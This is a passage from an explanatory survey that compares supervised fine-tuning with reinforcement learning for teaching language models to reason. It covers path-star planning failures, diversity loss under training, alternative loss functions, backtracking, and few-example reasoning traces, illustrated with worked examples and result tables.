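With standard training, all three models did about as well as choosing a path at random. They had still learned the lookup, because when the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that path to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Compounding errors contributed little to the failure. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini could complete paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy.

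To test whether the lookup distracts the model from a first step it could otherwise learn, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which left nothing to look up. It still scored 50.2% with two short paths and 10.4% with ten. The harm therefore comes from the loss of information. The model could have learned about the whole path from the later nodes, but under teacher forcing it learns from them only to follow edges.

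The success of reversed training shows that the networks can represent a solution and that ordinary training can find one if the steps come in a convenient order. Teacherless training is less reliable, and when it scored zero, the model usually could not fit even the training data. But where it worked, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes near the goal first, as if it had found the backward route without being told to. GPT-Mini also learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, though it learned fastest when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse.

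This finding is awkward support for the view that SFT teaches only form. Proponents of that view blame the fixed reference answer for hiding other valid solutions, but a path-star problem has only one solution. RL may not help here either, because a reward for the correct path would indicate whether the model's first node was right, and the reference answer already provides that information. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that a model could discover the right plan from feedback on its own attempts if it gave that plan almost no probability.

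"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" conjectures that the failure extends beyond graphs, but does not test this. For example, a novelist may have to decide on a character's secret past before writing the opening conflict, even though readers learn the secret only later. A model that can see both the conflict and the secret will find the resolution easy to predict, and may never learn that the novelist planned the secret first.

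### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moved from puzzles with one answer to four tasks in which a model should produce many different answers. One task, sibling discovery, is based on puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the joke's inventor has to think of it early. In this task, the model learns a graph of parents and children from examples and must write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. Another task asks for triangles, sets of three nodes that are all connected to each other. In the other two, which need no stored knowledge, the model must invent a scrambled list of edges that can be rearranged into a single circle in one task and a single line in the other.

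The researchers scored a large sample of outputs from each model:

creativity = (number of different outputs that obey the rules and are not in the training data) / (number of outputs sampled)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs obey the rules, 600 of these are copies of training examples, and 100 of the other 300 are repeats. The score is then 200 / 1,000, or 0.2.

Teacher forcing allows a shortcut here too. Once the model has seen two siblings, it can identify the parent as the node connected to both, so training does little to teach it to choose a parent first. Instead, it has to learn which children can follow each other. With 10 parents with 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. So next-token training should need much more data here, but it should not fail completely, and its disadvantage should shrink as the data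 grows.

The main experiments used Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Fine-tuning it with a mixture of the teacherless and ordinary losses raised its creativity score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, compared with the ordinary loss alone, even though the researchers had picked a learning rate that suited next-token training. When the next-token models scored badly, they had usually repeated training examples rather than broken the rules. A small diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills in all positions over several rounds, also beat a next-token Transformer of similar size. But teacherless training brought little or no gain in the small Transformers.

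Another change, seed-conditioning, gets variety from random input instead of the random choice of tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues put a random, meaningless string (the seed) in front of each training example, and gave the model a fresh string for each output. Gemma then produced varied and original answers even when the software always took the most probable token, and longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, its creativity score was close to zero even with random sampling, because it kept producing the same outputs.

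Nobody knows exactly why this works, since the seeds are unrelated to the examples. One suggestion is that a seed lets the model commit to one idea at the outset, instead of having to keep track of many possible ideas while it computes each token. In the smaller models, part of the benefit came from a default setting that restricted sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. On two of the tasks, seeds beat ordinary sampling only because of this restriction.

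The evidence from real text is limited. On one collection of news articles, larger GPT-2 models trained with the multi-token loss wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality. Smaller models did not, and the effect did not always appear on another collection. These results are more relevant to the complaint about fixed references than the path-star graph is, because there are many valid answers and next-token training led models to memorise the ones they saw. But Nagarajan and colleagues did not compare SFT with RL, and they point out that methods designed to improve a single answer need not produce original or varied ones.

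### Other ways to learn the path

The path-star result proves less if a small change can undo it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed the prompt. When the edges of each path stayed in order and the question came before the graph, ordinary teacher forcing succeeded in all 11 training runs for each number of paths from two to five. It never succeeded when the edges were fully shuffled. A left-to-right model can only pass information forward, so it needs different rules depending on whether a connecting edge comes earlier or later in the list. Frydenlund proved that such a model can still represent a solution, and doubted that the problem would affect tasks that don't require piecing a graph together from shuffled edges.

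Five months later, Frydenlund got left-to-right models to learn the task with shuffled edges as well, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). One method was to hide or replace some of the answer tokens in training. If the model has to predict T in the example without seeing B, it can trace one edge back from the goal R. Finding B requires that step too, as part of a longer search, so the easier prediction now prepares the model for the harder one. Frydenlund calls the 2024 claim about next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

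The diagnosis holds up better than that verdict suggests, because hiding answer tokens works by removing the information that Bachmann and Nagarajan had blamed. But the paper does show that the remedy can be minor, since randomly masking tokens is a common addition to ordinary training, although these methods became less reliable as the graphs grew. The paper also helps explain why the failure was so complete, because the puzzle contains only one decision, and with full teacher forcing no easier step leads up to it.

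Another remedy keeps the true answer in view but asks the model for more than one future token. In multi-token prediction, the model has k output layers. Given the text so far, one predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. The loss averages over them:

L(θ) = − Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log πₘ(yₜ₊ₘ | x, y₁, …, yₜ), with m from 1 to k

At S, the model in the example would have to predict both B and T. It has not seen B yet, so it cannot find T by looking up B, but T is only one edge back from the goal. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy on graphs with two five-node paths from 50% to 100%, given 500,000 training graphs. After training, the model still wrote one token at a time. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra prediction trains one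 layer to find the goal so that the other can trace the edge back from it.

They then removed the shortcut by using a binary tree, in which the path branches at every node. Next-token training began to work and improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token training was still better in most settings. A method that fails on the star can therefore work on the tree, which looks harder, because each decision in the tree gives the model something to learn from.

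The benefit of multi-token training varied widely between two other kinds of problem. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. In 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

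Next-token training can also succeed if the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the edges of one large path-star graph and practise finding some of its paths. The models could then find paths they had never seen whole, even on massive graphs. Their internal representations placed nodes according to distance in the graph, including nodes that never appeared together in training, so finding the right path took one step of comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. Supplying the edges in both directions was important for this. In the original puzzle, which Nagarajan also helped design, every prompt contains a new graph, so a learned map of one graph is no use.

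### From toy graphs to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledged that they had not tested very large models and did not know whether the failure affects ordinary text. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), which uses the star graph to compare kinds of language model, notes that any graph with junctions can be built from stars. That could mean the failure matters more widely, but the binary tree shows that a combination of stars may be easier to learn than a single one.

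Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) report the most direct test on large models in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained models to name only the first node on the path, with no written working, and kept the distance to the goal fixed within each training run. A Transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task with three nodes after the start, as in the example above, but not with four. The shortest graphs in the 2024 experiments had four, so the two results agree. Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in the prompt and its separate reasoning switched off.

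Scale therefore helped very little with depth, although the larger models easily handled more paths. The limit was mainly on discovering the method. Models fine-tuned only on graphs with five nodes after the start did better than chance on graphs with six, seven or eight, while models fine-tuned on those longer graphs never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which small Transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training data mixed short problems with long ones. A developer can do the same in SFT by changing the examples without changing the loss.

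Star graphs are designed with meaningless node labels and no partial clues, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains hints about which approach to try. Models trained on ordinary text do look ahead to some extent. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers could predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar range for models while they write out their reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, the correct one was among the five best guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell for later tokens, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern. Such tests can miss some planning, however, because a model may hold a general plan without having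 settled on the words.

### Writing the plan before the answer

The most important reply for SFT on worked solutions is that the model can write out its planning instead of doing it silently. A trace for the example could read "R comes from T, T comes from B, B comes from S" and then give the path. The model could find every token in this trace by a lookup, including the B that was so hard to learn before. Teacher forcing now helps, because each revealed step is what the model needs for the next one.

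Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces that worked backwards from the goal. After only 20 training updates, the models solved graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead, the most the researchers tried. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps to train the small Transformer to work without them. It learned to solve graphs with two paths and six nodes after the start, twice the depth it had managed without traces.

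Bachmann and Nagarajan had already noted that training on written reasoning would get around the failure, and that theoretical work supports this when the reasoning comes before the answer. Their result is therefore a weak argument against SFT on full reasoning traces, but a stronger one against SFT on bare answers or on polished solutions that omit the planning. For example, a calculus textbook proof may begin "let δ = ε/3" and explain only in its last line why it divides by three. The writer worked this out backwards on scrap paper. A model trained on the printed proof sees δ first, as it saw B, and can follow every later line without learning how to choose δ.

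## Why one reference solution gives no signal about other valid ones

The path-finding puzzle has one correct answer, but most mathematics problems have several valid solutions. According to the exploration argument against SFT, training on one of them gives the model no sign that the others also work. The arithmetic of a single training step supports this, but it also shows that RL favours some valid solutions over others.

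### How one update moves four valid methods

Suppose a problem has four valid methods, A, B, C and D, and the reference solution uses B. A model uses A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1, and C and D with probability 0.05 each. It answers wrongly with probability 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each method as a single choice, like one token, and group all the wrong answers into one more choice.

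The network computes a number called a logit for each choice and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit makes that choice more likely and the others less likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what a step of SFT does to the logits. Leaving aside the step size, it is

change in logit i = (1 if i is the reference, otherwise 0) − pᵢ

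where pᵢ is the current probability of choice i. For RL, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, give the average change over the model's own attempts:

change in logit i = pᵢ × (rᵢ − mean reward)

If every valid method earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.6. In plain RL, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, method A then gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16, and wrong answers get 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24.

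| Choice | Probability | SFT, reference uses B | RL, on average | SFT, references spread evenly over A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.16 | −0.15 |
| Method B | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| Method C | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Method D | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Wrong answers | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.40 |

With one reference, SFT pushes method A down by 0.4, as hard as it pushes down the wrong answers. The push on any answer other than the reference depends only on the probability the model gives it, not on whether it is valid. In an example from Li and colleagues, training on the sentence "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely, although "tea" would fit just as well. If training went on long enough, the reference would take all the probability.

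The exploration argument is therefore correct about SFT on a single reference. It is less convincing about RL, which raises all four valid methods but raises A four times as much as B and eight times as much as C or D, because the model samples A most often and so A collects the most reward. Dang and colleagues studied a simplified setting with several equally good choices and one bad one. They proved that without a penalty for drifting from the starting point, both GRPO and a simpler RL algorithm end up always using a single good choice. With the penalty, if the simpler algorithm converges, the good choices keep their original proportions. In the example these are 8 : 2 : 1 : 1, so a model that no longer made mistakes would still use A two thirds of the time.

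RL also does little to reinforce a method the model almost never tries. If the probability of B were 0.001, SFT on the reference would raise its logit by 0.999, while RL would raise it by less than 0.001 on average. A group of eight attempts would include B less than 1% of the time. Moving a model from A to a method it almost never used changes how it solves the problem, so the missing signal about alternatives does not by itself show that SFT teaches only form.

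The last column of the table shows SFT with the same loss but different data. If the reference solutions use the four methods equally often, the target for each is 0.25. SFT then raises B, C and D, and it raises C and D ten times as much as RL does. It lowers A only because the model uses A more than a quarter of the time. If training continued, the model would use all four methods equally and stop giving wrong answers. The limit in the first SFT column therefore comes as much from the data as from the loss.

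Such data doesn't need to contain four solutions to every problem. If the references for similar problems use different methods, a model that generalises between those problems can learn that several methods work. The risk is greater when all the references come from the same source. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much variety models lost at each stage of training. SFT on reasoning traces removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average, compared with 38% for SFT on ordinary instructions and answers. The paper links the larger loss to the traces, which came from only two teacher models. Traces and ordinary answers also differ in other ways, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the worked example.

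### The reward hidden in the SFT loss

The comparison with RL can be made exact. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT gradient for a reference y* as an average over answers drawn from the model. The model would write y* itself only with probability π(y* | x), so each time it did, that answer would have to count 1/π times to give the same average:

∇ log π(y* | x) = E[ (1 / π(y | x)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from the model

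The symbol 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The corresponding formula for RL has the reward in place of the first two factors here. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward of 1/π for reproducing the reference and 0 for any other answer.

In the example, the hidden reward for B is 1/0.1 = 10, and the mean reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The RL formula then gives 0.1 × (10 − 1) = +0.9 for B and 0.4 × (0 − 1) = −0.4 for A, which are the SFT figures in the table.

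Unlike an ordinary checker's reward, this one is zero for other valid methods and grows as the reference becomes less likely. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation mainly to this growth. They argue that it produces very large updates for unlikely references, which destabilise training and lead the model to overfit them. The reward of 10 has less effect than its size suggests, because the model would earn it in only one attempt out of ten, and the gradient on a single logit can never exceed 1. But SFT's gradient is still largest where the model gives the reference the lowest probability, which is where RL's is close to zero.

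### Dynamic fine-tuning

The correction that Wu and colleagues propose, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

L(θ) = − Σₜ [pₜ] log pₜ, with pₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The brackets mean that training treats this factor as a fixed weight. In the first section's three-token example, this cuts the least likely token's share of the loss from about three quarters to about a third.

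The researchers trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. The table shows average accuracy on a single try, in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
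| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On some of the harder tests, SFT made the models worse. The smaller Qwen model scored 15.88% on olympiad problems before fine-tuning, 12.63% after SFT and 27.08% after DFT. In another experiment, the researchers sampled four answers per question from this model and trained it on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Its average score was 23.97% with ordinary SFT on these answers and 35.43% with DFT, compared with 32.00% for GRPO, an RL method. DFT can match RL on this measure without generating new answers during training, at least at this model size.

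But DFT still gives no signal about other valid methods. In the worked example, it pushes B up by 0.09 and pushes A and the wrong answers down by 0.04 each. Those are the average updates of RL with a checker that accepts only method B. Other valid methods still count as mistakes, though every push is smaller than with SFT.

The derivation does not fully explain the success either, because it applies to whole answers and the gain came from weighting token by token. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers by their probability, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.75%, about the same as before training. The weights were too small to be useful. For example, a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. A version that rescaled the weights to avoid this reached only 17.21%.

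After DFT, some training tokens had become much more likely and others much less likely. The least likely ones were generally words such as "the" and "let", and punctuation. DFT may therefore help partly because it stops the model from learning to copy the reference author's wording. If so, ordinary SFT on worked solutions goes wrong partly because it puts too much weight on style.

DFT loses SFT's ability to teach a model things to which it assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, the test of facts from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues also warn that DFT may work poorly on hard or unusual examples, because the model assigns them low probability and so learns little from them. Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone is not enough to distinguish a hard reasoning step from a badly chosen word. Ignoring unlikely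 tokens therefore removes some noise but may also remove the one step in a solution that the model did not know.

### What happens to repeated attempts

If SFT takes probability away from valid alternatives, a model should gain less from repeated attempts the longer it is trained. Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k tries. For large k, it should level off or fall as training continues, even while accuracy on a single try improves.

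Dang and colleagues recount that Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced the GSM8K school problems in 2021, had already seen this pattern. Single-try accuracy (pass@1) kept improving during fine-tuning, while pass@k started to fall early on. Dang and colleagues saw the same when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased problems. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

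They also sampled 100 answers to each test problem from Gemma at different points in training. As training continued, the shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations both fell. The model was settling on one line of reasoning per problem, right or wrong. That pushes the success rate for each problem towards 0 or 1, so average pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises.

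For example, take a test with two problems, each of which a model solves half the time. Pass@1 is 0.5, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. After more training, the model always solves the first problem and solves the second one time in ten. Pass@1 has risen to 0.55, but pass@4 has fallen to about 0.67, because extra tries do nothing for the first problem and little for the second. Dang and colleagues express the general point as an upper limit:

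average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

Here m is the average error rate on a single try and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. SFT lowers m but raises v.

Some of this loss of diversity is unavoidable, since a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer distinct answers. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separated this unavoidable loss from the rest in experiments that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play games. In most runs, diversity fell much faster than accuracy rose during the first few passes through the data, and by more than the accuracy gain required.

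The model still seems to retain the alternatives. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late version from the same fine-tuning run. The combined model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also did better on a single try than the late version. Sampling more randomly also increased variety, but it made individual answers worse.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 30 competition problems. The model's answers became less varied, but pass@k still rose, though more slowly. The larger model and broader dataset may both have helped, but 30 problems are too few to measure small differences reliably.

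RL can cause a similar loss. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@1 barely changed. However, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent drop in pass@5 or pass@10 for RL-trained models.

### Losses that preserve diversity

Some researchers have tried to preserve the alternatives by changing the SFT loss. Li and colleagues object that the ordinary loss takes probability from every alternative and never stops doing so. In its simplest form, their method, GEM, takes probability only from the currently most likely choice and stops once that choice is the reference. In the worked example, GEM would lower A's logit and raise B's until B overtook A, leaving the logits of C and D unchanged.

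*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proved that the smoother version used in practice amounts to applying the ordinary SFT loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. At one setting, sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives two choices 0.75 and 0.25, the sharpened copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then computed as if the model were already 90% confident, so training changes the model less, and the probabilities used for sampling stay more spread out.

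Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8 points higher on programming and 5 points higher on chat after GEM than after ordinary SFT. GEM often matched the other methods with half as many samples.

Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with focal loss, an older method from computer vision that gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. They call the result TOFU. They first checked how much variety ordinary SFT removes by testing six models on two kinds of creative writing. In 11 of the 12 cases, answers to the same prompt overlapped more after SFT. The exception was a Qwen3 model whose earlier training still showed in its answers.

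For mathematics, they fine-tuned three models on 100,000 worked solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of several tries, followed by the average accuracy per try.

| Loss | MATH500 | Minerva | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 84.8 / 54.2 | 30.9 / 15.1 | 81.7 / 60.1 |
| GEM | 83.2 / 59.0 | 34.9 / 15.1 | 76.2 / 61.5 |
| TOFU | 86.0 / 53.8 | 38.6 / 14.7 | 88.0 / 46.8 |

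Models trained with TOFU solved more problems when given several tries but did no better with one, and on GSM8K they did 13 points worse. GEM's results were mixed. DFT, unlike focal loss, gives more weight to tokens that the model already assigns high probability, and its reported gains are in accuracy per try. Which loss looks better therefore depends on whether a developer cares about accuracy on a single try or over several.

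None of these losses provides a signal that method C is valid. They limit how much SFT lowers the probability of C, but they do the same for wrong answers that the model already gave high probability. Their value depends on how good the base model's alternatives were.

A common reason for preserving variety is to give later RL more to choose from, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Dang and colleagues continued with RL, their averaged model improved more steadily than the final SFT version. But *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the next-token loss during pretraining and found that models with more concentrated probabilities did better after RL than models with more varied output. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many SFT losses on logic puzzles, each followed by the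 same RL. For one small Qwen model, a loss that counted only tokens to which the model already gave high probability produced the best results after SFT and the worst after RL. Pass@k after SFT did not reliably predict the ranking after RL either.

### Learning to retreat from a dead end

Polished solutions usually leave out planning and failed attempts, so a model trained on them sees few examples of backtracking (giving up a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier choice). Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, studied how this omission hurts performance on a graph similar to the path-star graph in the previous section.

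A start node leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K pairs of nodes, called diamonds, and ends in a leaf. The two nodes of a diamond have L parallel edges between them, while a single edge joins each diamond to the next:

fork — l₁ ≡ r₁ — l₂ ≡ r₂ — … — leaf

The model has to reach one particular leaf. It chooses each move based only on the last edge it crossed and the direction it crossed it in. At first it picks at random among all the edges at its current node, including the one it just crossed. This represents a base model that takes only legal steps but has no strategy.

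SFT trains the model on shortest paths from the start to the leaves. These paths only ever go forwards, so training makes forward moves certain. They contain no example of a model on its way back from a wrong leaf, so the probabilities for that situation stay as they were. RL rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each step. Attempts that wander back and forth in a wrong branch cost a lot, so the model learns to leave the branch directly. With L = 5, the probabilities of the useful moves are:

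| Situation | Useful move | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going forwards, at l | Cross the diamond | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Going forwards, at r | Go on to the next diamond | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Coming back, at r | Cross the diamond backwards | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Coming back, at l | Go on towards the fork | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

After SFT, the model gets back through one diamond without turning round with probability 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If it turns round, it moves forward without error to the wrong leaf and has to start the retreat again. With K = 15, the chance of getting from the leaf back to the fork without turning round is about one in seven trillion.

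Wei and Kim prove that the average search time is of order W × K after RL and W × Lᴷ after SFT, where K is the number of diamonds. For W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, their RL-trained model took 4WK = 900 steps, while the expression for SFT gives 15 × 5¹⁵, or about 460 billion. This is only a lower bound. The formula behind it grows by a factor of 7.2 per diamond instead of 5, so the true figure is higher.

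SFT makes this model far worse. The untrained model is an ordinary random walk, and the standard formula for such walks gives about 50,000 steps on the same graph. It often reverses direction, but it doesn't go all the way back to the leaf each time.

The gap shrinks when the model can remember more of its search. Wei and Kim also considered a helper program that stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. With this helper, the search time after SFT grows only as W × K × L, and RL is still faster by a factor of L. A real language model has some of the information this helper supplies, because it can reread its own trace to check which approaches it has already tried.

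The proof relies on other simplifications too:

- The model does not know which leaf is the target. A real model reads the question and can often rule out a bad approach before trying it.
- All branches are identical, and the training follows only the sign of an exactly calculated average gradient. Real RL estimates its gradients from a limited number of attempts.
- Each situation has its own separate parameters, so practice at going forwards cannot affect going back. In a neural network the two share parameters, and a base model has already read some text in which people change their minds.

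Wei and Kim also ran simulations with a more common RL algorithm and with a one-layer Transformer, and both learned to search efficiently. These were still small models on the same kind of graph. The result shows that training on shortest paths can fail to teach backtracking, but we cannot tell from this how much a large model loses by training on polished proofs.

Yu and colleagues cite it among the evidence that SFT mainly reshapes behaviour and does not create reasoning ability. Another theorem in the same paper makes that reading hard to defend. If SFT uses the RL-trained model's traces instead of shortest paths, the new model also learns to retreat, and its search time is again of order W × K. The loss is still next-token loss on fixed references that the student did not write. The only difference is that these references include wrong turns and the way back from them. In simulations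 with six branches, the search also became faster as Wei and Kim gave examples of retreat at a larger share of the places where the model could turn back.

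## Reasoning learned from very few examples, and from wrong ones

In early 2025, researchers found that training an existing model on about 1,000 long reasoning traces, including their wrong turns, could make it much better at competition mathematics. Others then deliberately corrupted such data with wrong answers, random digits or garbled text, and models trained on it still improved. A model can hardly learn mathematics from false statements, so these experiments revived the view that SFT teaches only the format of reasoning.

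### A thousand traces

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 models showed that a model could solve harder problems by writing longer reasoning traces, an ability OpenAI credited to large-scale RL. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar effect.

The researchers collected 59,029 questions, just over half of them from one large set of mathematics problems, and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model, write a trace and a solution for each. Dropping failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581, and dropping those that either of two Qwen models could already answer left 24,496. From these, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long traces. The final 1,000 questions covered 50 subjects and included 384 that skipped the later filters because the researchers trusted their sources.

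Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems). On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 49.0% to 56.6%. A technique called budget forcing raised the AIME score further, to 17 problems. When the model was about to end its trace, the software suppressed the end marker and added "Wait", so the model kept going.

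*LIMO*, which Ye, Huang and colleagues published in February 2025, reported similar gains from fewer than 1,000 examples, also chosen for difficulty and variety. Both groups concluded that pretraining had exposed the model to so much reasoning that it already had the ability, and a few good examples could bring it out, much as *LIMA* had argued for chat. Yang (2026), one of the researchers who started the s1 project, discusses this kind of result in the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability".

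The scores fit that account but don't establish it. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions at random, only for variety, or only for long traces, the model did around 30% worse on AIME. All these sets had the same teacher and format, so something besides format must have mattered. The starting model could also already use the ordinary format, because its developers had tuned it to answer questions.

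Even 1,000 long traces contain a lot of text. At 4,000 tokens each, they would total four million tokens, more than five times as many as *LIMA*'s whole training set. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training on the 1,000. But DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it reached 72.6% on AIME. Those examples came from a different teacher, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from their number.

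Many of the 1,000 solutions were also wrong. The language model that graded them marked only 53.6% as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, whether or not it led to a correct answer.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a trace matter. They used the same Qwen model and 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that writes long traces. In some versions they damaged the content by substituting traces with wrong answers, replacing digits at random, or removing words such as "wait" and "but".

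In other versions, the researchers damaged the structure by deleting steps, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from other problems. They first had another model split each trace into steps, dividing it at each check, backtrack or change of approach. They left the finished solution after each trace unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
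|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper prints an average of 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

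Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The collapse to 2.7% shows that this conclusion is too strong. If 70% of the digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A model that matched these proportions exactly would still rate the correct digit most likely. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the data contain no information about arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from noisy content, because random errors partly cancel out, but not that it can do without content.

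The results on structure are more surprising. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, although every step was still there. Models trained on shuffled traces wrote long answers full of the usual keywords, and over 92% of their answers opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. A model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many keywords as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%. These models learned to imitate the style of long reasoning, but their accuracy improved little or not at all.

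Training on only the polished solution, with every step deleted, made the model worse. Training on ordinary short solutions from a public collection also made it worse, lowering its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Small differences between the averages mean little because a quarter of each average comes from the 30 AIME problems. Li and colleagues found that the original model solved 16.7% of those problems, three fewer problems than *s1* reported.

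### Ten examples

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, on only ten examples, repeated 20 times. The examples were ordinary step-by-step solutions generated by the developers' own tuned version of the model. This table shows the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
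|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Orderly solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters in the text | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that does not match the final answer | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

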